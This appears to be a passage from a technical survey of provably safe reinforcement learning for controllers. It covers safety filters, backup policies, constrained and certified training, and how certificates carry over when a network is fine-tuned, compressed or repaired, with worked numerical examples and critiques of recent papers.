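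Now the engineer starts the system at 0.79 and at −0.79, which is allowed, and finds an error of 0.02 each time. At x = 1 the error can be at most 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.21 = 0.0515. This is less than the slack there, 0.1285, and all of S is verified after two measurements, neither of which involved any risk. The result depends heavily on the constant 0.15, which, as with any learned model, has to come from outside the data.

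The methods in this family usually model the unknown part with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an error band for every state and action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* summarises the requirements as a rough model, an initial safe set and a backup controller. The resulting guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, and the computation scales poorly.

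Vignola and colleagues replace the error band with a finite number of sampled models, each a plausible version of the dynamics. Before each episode they look for a policy that meets a tightened safety limit in all the sampled models at once. If at least one sample is close to the truth, the limit holds on the real system too. They assume a known bound B on how far the real dynamics can depart from the initial model, and at least one policy that is safe under every model this bound allows. The number of samples M that their proof requires is

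M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(½B² + φ))),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure, n is the number of state variables, and φ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. With n = 4, δ = 0.01 and φ = 1, the formula gives about 1,900 samples for B = 1 and about 750,000 for B = 2. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and say that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but a run with fewer samples doesn't have the formal guarantee.

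The guarantee covers every training episode, including the first, which many constrained learning methods can't offer. It limits only the expected cost of each episode, so the actual cost of a single episode may still exceed the limit.

If a method uses the same data to grow a region and to certify it, the region will tend to include states that look safe only because of chance errors in those data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) avoids this by growing the region on one data set and certifying it on another.

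### Safety filters

A safety filter, like the one on Clement and colleagues' racing car, replaces any action that would lead out of the safe set. In the running example, the filter allows an action u at x if 1.1x + 0.1u lies in S, so at x = 1 it must replace any action above −1. An untrained policy with θ = 0 outputs 0 there, the filter changes this to −1, and the state stays at 1. With the filter, no value of θ can take the system out of S.

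Oh and colleagues prove that a system never leaves the largest controlled invariant set within its constraints if every episode starts in that set and a perfect filter intervenes exactly when an action would lead out of it. This holds for any sequence of policies that any learning algorithm produces. In a simulated benchmark, they observed no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training.

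A policy that is optimal in the filtered environment provably performs as well as the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays in place at deployment.

During filtered training, the reward and the next state depend only on the action the system executes. At x = 1, the filter turns a proposal of 0 and a proposal of 50 into the same action, so both lead to the same result and training doesn't favour either. The network therefore doesn't have to learn what to do at the edge of S, because the filter corrects its actions there. The safety guarantee applies to the network together with its filter, and a covering check of the network alone may well fail.

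A filter that intervenes only at the last moment also leaves no margin for disturbances. With θ = 0, the filtered system sits on the edge of S at x = 1, and the smallest disturbance pushes it out. The filter therefore needs a margin for w̄, as a certificate does.

### Filters with a backup policy

Finding the controlled invariant set is the hard part. Suppose that the actuator in the example can deliver at most 0.5 in either direction. From x = 0.6, the best available next state is 0.66 − 0.05 = 0.61, and the state keeps growing from there. A filter that only checks whether the next state is in S would accept this, then run out of acceptable actions a few steps later. The filter has to intervene before the state passes 0.5. This limit is easy to calculate with one state variable, but with ten, using a grid is infeasible.

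*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids computing the set. Its method, PS2-RL, uses a backup policy and a small base set within which a simple controller provably keeps the system. A state counts as safe if the backup policy, starting there, reaches the base set within time T without violating a constraint. The filter can test this by simulating the backup policy from the current state.

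For the car, the backup policy could be full braking and the base set could contain the cars that have stopped short of the wall. With T = 2 seconds, the safe set includes cars at up to 10 m/s that have enough room to stop. With T = 1 second, it excludes every car faster than 5 m/s, even one a kilometre from the wall. A longer T makes the safe set larger but gives the filter more constraints to process.

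PS2-RL trains in two phases:

1. A network learns the backup policy. It earns β^N, with β below 1, if it reaches the base set safely in N steps, and nothing if it fails, so it learns to get there quickly.
2. A second network learns the task. A final layer simulates the backup policy, works out which actions keep the backup available, and outputs the allowed action closest to the network's proposal.

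The backup network doesn't need its own certificate. If it performs badly from some state, the simulation shows this and the state is excluded from the safe set, so poor training shrinks the set but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Yun and colleagues prove that any task network is safe when its output passes through the layer, even if its training hasn't converged, provided that the system starts in the safe set.

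The proof assumes exactly known dynamics and no random disturbances. The layer also checks the backup trajectory at only finitely many times, so safety between those times depends on Lipschitz conditions and a fast enough control rate. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

The main experiment simulates a quadrotor with ten state variables that has to follow a vertical loop. The loop rises to 3.5 metres but the ceiling is at 3 metres, so good tracking conflicts with safety. Over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each, PS2-RL had no violations and a typical position error of 0.59 metres. With a hand-designed backup policy instead of the learned one, there were also no violations, but the error was 1.34 metres. The learned backup could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one.

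Yun and colleagues removed the layer after training to see what it contributes. The share of safe episodes fell to 0%, as one would expect from a network that has learned to aim for a point above the ceiling and rely on the layer to stop it. When they instead added the layer only after training, all episodes were safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse. Training with the filter in place is therefore better, as Oh and colleagues also recommend.

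The guarantee for data gathering covers only the task phase. Episodes may end in a crash while the backup network is learning, but that training can take place in simulation because PS2-RL already assumes an exact model.

### Action sets in which every choice is safe

Another approach needs no filter because it gives the network only safe options. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), the network chooses from a finite list of feedback controllers instead of setting the action itself. If each controller on the list keeps the same set S forward-invariant, then any way of switching between them does too. This follows by induction, because from any state in S, the next state is also in S whichever controller the network picks.

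In the running example, the list could contain θ = 1.5, 2 and 3. An engineer checks each value once. After that, a network can choose any of them at every step, even at random, and the system stays in S. This makes data gathering, every intermediate policy and the final policy safe. The guarantee holds for any weights, so it needs no Lipschitz bound for the network and still holds after retraining. However, the network can never do anything that isn't on the list.

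Everything depends on all the controllers sharing one invariant set. Here the proof by Tsai and colleagues has a gap. Their theorem shows that each controller is stable and has an invariant set of its own, whose shape depends on the controller. They then conclude that one safe set is invariant under all of them, which doesn't follow. Consider two controllers for a system with two state variables:

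- Controller A takes (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0).
- Controller B takes (x₁, x₂) to (0, 2x₁).

Controllers A and B, each used alone, bring every state to zero within two steps. Alternating between them takes (1, 0) to (0, 2), then to (4, 0), then to (0, 8), and the state keeps growing without bound. Controller A keeps the box |x₁| ≤ 2, |x₂| ≤ 1 invariant and controller B keeps the box |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 2 invariant, but neither box is invariant under both controllers.

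Tsai and colleagues also define the safe set as a ball around the target and argue that it is invariant because the controllers are stable. The same example shows that stability does not guarantee that a ball is invariant, since controller A moves the state from (0, 1) to (2, 0), which is further from zero, before bringing it to zero.

The idea is sound, and an engineer can close the gap by finding a single Lyapunov function that works for every controller on the list, or by checking directly that each controller keeps the chosen set invariant. Tsai and colleagues report that all the policies they evaluated in simulations of a hovering quadcopter stayed safe. This is evidence about those runs, but the claim that exploration is always safe requires one set that every controller keeps invariant.

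### Constrained optimisation

Constrained optimisation changes only the policy's weights θ, whereas filters and restricted action sets act on the system while it runs. It minimises a task cost J(θ) subject to a limit C(θ) ≤ α on a measure of safety violations. The usual algorithm updates θ to reduce J(θ) + λ(C(θ) − α), where the multiplier λ grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks when it doesn't.

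Convergence proofs for this algorithm concern the limit of training. In the running example, let J = ½θ², which penalises strong control, and require the next state from x = 1 to be at most 1. The updates move θ towards 0.0762λ, and λ grows as long as θ is below 1.313. Starting from zero, with λ changing slowly, θ climbs towards 1.313 without reaching it, so every policy produced during training is unsafe even though the limit is safe.

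This is common when safety and performance conflict, because the best policy then usually sits right at the limit, where S is only just invariant. Such a policy has no slack, so the covering check fails even for that policy. A stricter limit fixes both problems. If the next state from x = 1 must be at most 0.95, θ approaches 1.97 and passes 1.313 after finitely many updates.

Tan and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance ε and however long training has already run, some later policy will have C(θ) ≤ α + ε. This is weaker than their claim that the algorithm is certain to converge to a policy that meets the constraint. Training will keep producing policies that at least nearly meet the limit, but others, including the final one, may exceed it. An engineer should save the policies that meet the limit and verify one of them.

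Meeting the limit isn't the same as avoiding collisions, either. Tan and colleagues calculate C from the costs c_t of the individual steps with a smooth approximation of the maximum. For one episode of T steps it is

(1/κ) log[(1/T) Σ exp(κ c_t)].

This value always lies between the average and the true maximum. Suppose κ = 10 and an episode of 100 steps has a cost of 1, roughly the value at an obstacle's surface, in one step and zero in the others. The formula gives 0.54, so the episode would satisfy a limit of 0.6 despite the collision. A larger κ brings the result closer to the true maximum.

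Real training ends at widely varying distances from the limit. Yun and colleagues included two standard constrained methods, SAC-Lagrangian and CPO, in their comparison. On a simple lane-keeping task with three state variables, 30% of test episodes were safe with SAC-Lagrangian and 64% with CPO. On the quadrotor task, 59% and 70% were safe. Results also differed greatly between training runs of the same method, so one good run is weak evidence that the next will be good.

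### Certified training

Ordinary training computes its loss at individual states, so even a loss of zero doesn't show that the certificate condition holds at the states in between. Certified training computes the loss from bounds over whole sets of states. If the sets cover the region and the loss reaches zero, the condition holds throughout the region, and no separate verification is needed.

The covering check can serve as such a loss. Divide S into four cells, and for each cell take the amount by which the margin at the centre falls short of the required L_r ε. For the policy u = −θ tanh(x), the inner cells never fall short, and the two outer cells give a total of

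2 max(0, 0.1 − 0.0385θ).

At θ = 0 the loss is 0.2. Gradient descent raises θ until the loss reaches zero at θ = 2.60, which proves the policy safe. For θ between 1.313 and 2.60 the policy is already safe, but the loss is still positive because four cells are too coarse to prove safety. With 16 cells the loss reaches zero at θ = 1.49.

Zero loss proves nothing about the policies from earlier in training, and in this example those with θ below 1.313 were unsafe. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in a plot of training. At the start, none of the three conditions for a barrier certificate holds. The conditions on the unsafe states and the initial states are met first, and the condition on the direction of motion at the boundary is the last to hold everywhere.

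When the network being trained is the barrier function and the system it describes is fixed, training does not change the system's behaviour. An invalid barrier function halfway through training then means only that the proof is unfinished.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can train the controller and its certificate together, so the controller's behaviour does change. The method applies to systems with continuous random disturbances, and the certificate gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe state. For a bound of 95%, the certificate function must be at most 1 at the starting states and at least 20 at the unsafe ones, and it must decrease on average as the system runs.

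The method splits the cells that still contribute to the loss and merges others to keep the number of cells manageable. If a certificate satisfies all the conditions strictly, its loss provably approaches zero as the cells shrink. The method works for up to five state variables. A version for larger systems trains on sampled states, but its certificate may fail on a small part of the region.

### Three guarantees in one system

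*Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) combines several of these techniques to control a robot arm. A classical adaptive controller provides most of the torque, and a network trained by reinforcement learning adds a correction. A second network provides a Lyapunov function V, and a third estimates the dynamics that the equations leave out. A filter then makes the smallest change to the torque that will make V fall at a required rate.

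They separate three guarantees and state that each is independent of the others and that a certificate needs all three before deployment:

- The training-time guarantee says that the joint updates of the policy, V and the multiplier converge.
- The model-mismatch guarantee says that the filter still works when the learned dynamics are slightly wrong.
- The deployment-time guarantee extends what training found at sampled states to the whole operating region.

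The training-time guarantee covers convergence, not the arm's safety during training, and even in the limit it only keeps the average violation below a chosen level. Cirrincione and Fagiolini also list five ways in which their program differs from the algorithm in the theorem; for example, the program reuses old data. In one simulated training run, the tracking error jumped to 15.7 radians at episode 50, about two and a half full turns of a joint, before the program restored earlier weights. The filter was active, but it was enforcing a decrease in V while V itself was still changing.

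To allow for model error, the filter requires V to decrease by an extra L_V δ, where L_V bounds the gradient of V and δ is the largest error in the learned dynamics. L_V is estimated at up to 600, so an error of 0.001 needs a margin of 0.6. Training measures only an average error, which can be much smaller than δ. With a margin of 0.5, the arm tracked its path 6% worse than the classical controller. With no margin, it tracked 41% better. The paper highlights this best-performing version, but the model-mismatch guarantee doesn't cover it.

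The deployment-time guarantee bounds the worst violation in the region by the average violation at N sampled states plus a term proportional to (log(1/η)/N)^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of state variables and η is the permitted probability of error. For the arm, with d = 10, N = 100,000 and η = 0.05, the expression in N, d and η equals 0.42, and halving it would take 4,096 times as many samples. The added term is never zero, so the bound can limit the size of a violation but can't exclude one. Excluding violations would require V to fall faster than necessary at every state, by a margin larger than the bound.

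The 41% figure also applies only to a load of 0.4 kg, and training did best around that load. With no load and normal friction, the tracking error was 22.1 radians, compared with 0.5 for the classical controller. For a load of 0.2 kg and strong friction, the paper gives an error of 0.917 in a table and 0.272 in the text.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute the failure that occurs without a load to the filter. Its correction equals the violation divided by how strongly the torque influences V. When this influence is close to zero, even a small violation produces a large torque. For example, a violation of 0.1 and an influence of 0.001 give 100 newton metres, ten times the limit on the network's own correction. The formula does not limit the torque, so the stability proof holds only for motors that can deliver any torque the filter computes.

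## Changing a certified policy

Engineers often change a network after certifying it. They fine-tune it for a heavier load, round its weights to fit a smaller processor or prune connections that seem to have no effect. Each change produces a different closed loop F, so the old proof no longer applies directly, even if the new policy is safe.

Even a tiny change to a policy can break forward invariance. In the tanh example, where u = −θ tanh(x) and S = [−1, 1], the policy with θ = 1.32 keeps S forward-invariant. Rounding θ to 1.3 moves the successor of 1 to 1.001, which is outside S. At θ = 3, a change of the same size leaves S invariant because that policy has more slack.

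### A safe radius in weight space

The slack determines how far the weights can move before the proof fails. Let θ₀ be the certified weights, F_θ the closed loop with weights θ, and s the smallest margin of the certified policy on S. Suppose that at every state in S, the next state changes by at most L_θ per unit of weight change. Then for every x in S,

h(F_θ(x)) − (1 − α)h(x) ≥ s − L_h ‖F_θ(x) − F_θ₀(x)‖
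≥ s − L_h L_θ ‖θ − θ₀‖.

The last expression is non-negative if

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ s/(L_h L_θ).

Every policy within this radius therefore keeps S forward-invariant, without a new check.

In the tanh example the next state is 1.1x − 0.1θ tanh(x), so a unit change in θ moves it by at most 0.1 tanh(1) = 0.0762. With θ₀ = 3 and a slack of 0.1285, the radius is 0.1285/0.0762 = 1.687, which covers θ from 1.313 to 4.687. The true safe range runs from 1.313 to 27.57.

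The lower end is exact because the state 1 has the least slack, is the most sensitive to θ, and moves outwards when θ falls. The bound is very conservative at the upper end because it counts every change in θ as a loss of slack, even though raising θ from 3 at first increases the slack.

Verification usually gives only a lower bound on the slack, the smallest value of r(x_i) − L_r ε. With four cells this bound is 0.0155 and the radius shrinks to 0.20, while with 16 cells the bound is 0.1015 and the radius is 1.33. A finer grid than the original proof needed can therefore allow a larger radius when the policy is changed later. Disturbances use up the same slack, so reserving 0.05 for them reduces the radius from 1.687 to 1.03.

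The radius is measured from the certified policy, not from the latest update. A hundred updates of 0.02 in the same direction add up to 2, which exceeds the radius. To go further, an engineer can certify a policy inside the radius and compute a new radius around it. The new range around θ = 4.687 extends to 8.06, and three more such steps reach 27.57.

### Larger networks and compression

In a network with several layers, no single L_θ holds for all weights, because the weights of different layers multiply each other. In the policy u = −θ₂ tanh(θ₁x), for example, a change in θ₁ affects u more when θ₂ is larger. The engineer must therefore first choose a region of weights and bound L_θ on it. On the ball of radius 0.45 around θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 3, L_θ is at most 0.274, which permits a distance of 0.469. The whole ball is safe because its radius is below this distance, but it is much smaller than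 the range for one weight.

Small changes to many weights can add up. Rounding each of 4,096 weights to the nearest 0.01 changes each one by up to 0.005, but can move the whole weight vector by a Euclidean distance of up to √4,096 × 0.005 = 0.32.

Distance in weight space is also a poor measure of how much behaviour changes. Swapping two neurons along with their connections can change the weights a lot but leaves the policy unchanged. Comparing actions is often better. If the new policy's action differs from the old one's by at most ū at every state in S, not just on average, the certificate carries over when L_h L_fu ū ≤ s. In the tanh example, this allows ū up to 1.285. The comparison works even if the new network has a different architecture, for example if it is a small network trained to imitate a large one.

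Fine-tuning only the last layer is easier to certify. If the action is linear in those weights, the next state is linear in the action apart from a constant, and S is convex, then any weighted average of two safe settings is also safe, because its next state lies on the line segment between two states in S. In the tanh example, certifying θ = 1.4 and θ = 27 proves that every value between them is safe. This argument no longer applies if the action is clipped, because clipping breaks the linearity.

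### SafeAdapt

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) certifies a box of weights and then fine-tunes the policy inside it. It adapts a method from *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) that finds a region of weights that all meet a specification and moves any proposed update back into it. The guarantee holds whatever data or training algorithm produced the update. When there are several tasks, the weights must stay in the intersection of the tasks' regions.

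SafeAdapt has three steps:

1. List every state in which at least one action could lead to an unsafe state, and record the safe actions there.
2. Find the largest box of weights around the current policy for which the policy provably prefers a safe action in all the listed states.
3. Train on the new task, and after each update clip every weight to its interval.

The second step uses interval arithmetic with intervals for the weights, which bounds the network's outputs over the whole box. The network gives each action a probability, and the deployed policy takes the most probable one. If m actions are safe and their probabilities sum to more than m/(m + 1), the most probable action must be safe, because at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(m + 1) and the unsafe actions together have less than that.

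If a policy takes its most probable action, lowering the total probability of unsafe actions does not guarantee a safe choice. For example, a policy with two safe actions and one unsafe action, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 respectively, chooses a safe action. If a change to the policy shifts these to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, it chooses the unsafe action, even though that action's probability has fallen from 0.40 to 0.39.

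The proof covers every state rather than a sample of them, because it assumes finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that every listed state has a safe action, that the original policy passes the test, and that the deployed policy always takes its most probable action. Under these assumptions, the set of all safe states is forward-invariant for every policy in the box.

The assumption about safe actions fails for a system like the car, because braking can come too late. The engineer must then label an action unsafe if it leads out of a controlled invariant set. Anisimov and colleagues similarly suggest deriving the labels from a safety filter.

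The method was tested on two small grid worlds, with ten training runs each. In Frozen Lake the agent must avoid holes in the ice, and in Poisoned Apple it must avoid poisoned apples. The new task moves the holes or apples. The baselines include unrestricted fine-tuning and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task.

| Task and method | Old task: critical states handled safely | Old task: safe runs | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
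|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Poisoned Apple, all the test runs were safe with every method, so they did not reveal that two of the methods had made the policy unsafe in some states. SafeAdapt preserved safety on the old task but not the reward of 1.96 that the original policy had earned there.

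The guarantee applies only to the old task. An agent with a policy in the box still avoids the holes on the old map, but it may walk into a hole on the new one. The guarantee also does not cover the random actions the agent tries during fine-tuning.

The same idea can work for continuous states if a verifier bounds the next state over each cell of S and the box of weights together. In the tanh example, take x between 0.5 and 1 and θ between a and b. The next state is at most 1.1 − 0.1a tanh(0.5) and at least 0.55 − 0.1b tanh(1). Both bounds stay within S for a = 2.17 and b = 20.3. The cell from 0 to 0.5 also passes, and symmetry covers the negative states. Four cells are therefore enough to certify every θ from 2.17 to 20.3, a much wider range than the single radius gave. In deep networks, the intervals widen with each layer, and Anisimov and colleagues acknowledge that their box may become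 conservative for larger networks.

### Projection based on sampled rollouts

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) presents SCPO, a method that builds a new safe region around the weights at every update. SCPO starts from an already certified backup controller and adds a network whose last layer is initially zero, so the first policy is the backup controller.

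A list of functions g(θ) measures safety, and the policy passes if none of them is positive. SCPO can evaluate g by simulating the policy but doesn't need its gradient. It assumes that each component g_j curves by a limited amount:

g_j(θ + Δ) ≤ g_j(θ) + ∇g_j(θ) · Δ + ½ℓ_j ‖Δ‖².

For each update, SCPO does the following:

1. Propose an ordinary gradient step and evaluate g there.
2. Use this result and recent ones to estimate how g changes in the directions already tried.
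3. Find the combination of those directions that is closest to the proposed step and satisfies the bound.
4. Evaluate g at the resulting weights. If any component is positive, increase the ℓ_j and repeat.

The size of the optimisation in the third step depends on the number of stored updates and constraints, not on the number of weights, so it stays small even for a large network.

This bound depends on the direction of a change, unlike the radius. Suppose that in the tanh example g requires the successor of 1 to lie between −1 and 1. From θ = 3, the projection would shorten a step of −2 to −1.687 but leave a step of +10 unchanged, even though +10 exceeds the radius.

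The constants ℓ_j come from sampled slopes, which can be too small. This is less serious than it was for L_π, because the last step evaluates g directly before accepting an update. Cao and colleagues state that the certified region is forward-invariant under every policy that training produces. Their proof needs the conditions to hold at every state in the region, but the algorithm evaluates g only on "a curated validation set of safety-critical scenarios". If that set contains only the state 1, a weight that creates a defect near x = 0.5 has no effect on g, and training can change that weight freely.

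Their experiments have the same limitation. In a regression task, the network had to imitate a curve while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4, with checks at 64 points on [−3, 3], about 0.095 apart. The curve's slope reaches 11, and a network that steep could exceed the limit by up to 0.52 between two neighboring points. The learned curve flattens near the limit, so any excess is probably much smaller, but the experiment measures violations at the same 64 points and could not detect an excess between them.

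In the control task, the policy learned to move a point mass by imitating a deliberately harmful expert. The learned policy became more like the expert but, as estimated from simulations, still reached the target from the region where the backup controller does. The expert failed from a substantial part of the state space.

SCPO could produce certificates if g required a margin of L_r ε at every state of a covering grid. The verifier would have to recompute L_r for each candidate, since L_π changes with the weights. Every accepted update would then pass the covering check, but the verifier would need to run the full check on every candidate.

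### Forward invariance of weights and of states

"Forward invariance" can also describe the path of the weights during training. In 2020 Sun, Kim and How, in *FISAR*, used it in this way. Let C(θ) be the policy's expected total cost minus the permitted amount, so that C(θ) ≤ 0 means the policy meets its limit. They require each update direction θ̇ to satisfy

∇C(θ) · θ̇ ≤ −a(C(θ)),

where a is an increasing function with a(0) = 0. This is the barrier condition with weights in place of physical states and training time in place of physical time. By Nagumo's theorem, weights that start with C(θ) ≤ 0 continue to satisfy it. A second neural network proposes the updates, and a projection makes them satisfy the inequality.

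The theorem applies to continuous training, but real updates are discrete steps that can jump over the boundary. Sun and colleagues rely on a small learning rate to keep the difference small. If the weights start outside the limit, C(θ) approaches zero but need not reach it. Sun and colleagues list a linear a with slope 20 and a learning rate of 0.001. With these values, the violation has to shrink by only about 2% per update, so up to 9% of it may remain after 120 updates.

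In simulations of a point avoiding two obstacles, the violation fell almost monotonically over five runs. A standard constrained method was noisier, and another never met the limit.

Sun and colleagues explain that their invariant set is a set of weights, whereas a barrier function's is a set of states. A reader who sees only the phrase "forward-invariant safe reinforcement learning" could easily miss the difference. In the tanh example, suppose runs start uniformly in S and at most 5% of them may ever leave it. Every weight θ from 1.284 to 3 meets this limit. Training could lower θ from 3 to 1.29 without leaving that set of weights, yet at θ = 1.29 the state 1 moves to 1.002, outside S.

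Conversely, the policy with θ = 3 keeps S forward-invariant, but a later update can still take θ to 1. Keeping the weights within a chosen set guarantees that S stays forward-invariant only if every policy with weights in that set keeps S forward-invariant. SafeAdapt meets this requirement for finite systems, with the set of safe states as S.

### What to check again

S, h and the grid can stay the same even when the weights change by more than the radius. The verifier recomputes L_π and the margin at each checked state, and splits cells where the new margin is too small. Stored parts of other proofs may be harder to reuse. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), a verifier can reuse a cached proof about a linear program if that program's constraints have not changed. But a program that encodes the network contains the network's weights,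 so fine-tuning usually changes the constraints.

Updates can be designed so that they always preserve some properties. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* uses networks whose output is the solution of an equation, and applies a projection after each update to ensure that the equation always has exactly one solution. The finished controller still needs a separate stability check.

The verifier may also not support a new architecture. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), one repair method added a small patch network for the states where the original controller failed. The verifier didn't support the patched architecture, so the repaired controller received no certificate.

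A change in the dynamics uses up slack, just as a disturbance does. If there is too little slack to cover the change, the verifier has to recompute the bounds for f and every margin, even though the network is the same.

A new constraint can invalidate more of S than the area it forbids. Suppose an obstacle appears between 0.4 and 0.5 in the tanh example, with θ = 3. The state 0.6 is outside the obstacle but moves to 0.499, which is inside it. Near the obstacle each step is shorter than 0.1, so no trajectory from above can jump over it, and every state above 0.5 eventually lands in it. The engineer must therefore either change the policy or remove every state above 0.4, which leaves [−1, 0.4].

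*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* handles new obstacles by drawing a box around each one and keeping the old policy and certificate outside it. Inside the box, the method first adjusts only the certificate, then the policy as well, and retrains locally if both attempts fail. It must also check that states entering the box start in the new certificate's safe set and that states leaving it land in the old certificate's safe set. With five new obstacles across four benchmarks, the repair always succeeded, within tens of seconds on average. Full retraining failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, the repair was 17.3 times faster. The repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward on average.

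A runtime monitor offers some protection if a change to the policy might go unnoticed. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes one that predicts where the system could go over a short horizon and verifies the certificate there. The monitor needs no access to the controller, so it can keep working after an update, but it checks the certificate only in the predicted region.

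| Change | What still holds | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, within the safe radius | The certificate, with less slack | Distance from the certified weights |
| Weights, beyond the radius | S, h and the bounds for f | L_π and every margin |
| Architecture | S, h and the bounds for f | Whether the verifier supports it, then L_π and every margin |
| Dynamics, by less than the slack allows | The certificate, with less slack | A bound on the change at every state in S |
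| Dynamics, by more | h and L_π | The bounds for f and every margin, possibly with a new S |
| Looser constraints | The whole certificate | Nothing |
| Tighter constraints, S still inside them | Forward invariance of S | That S lies within the new constraint set |
| Tighter constraints, S partly outside them | F and its Lipschitz constant | A new S and h, and every margin |
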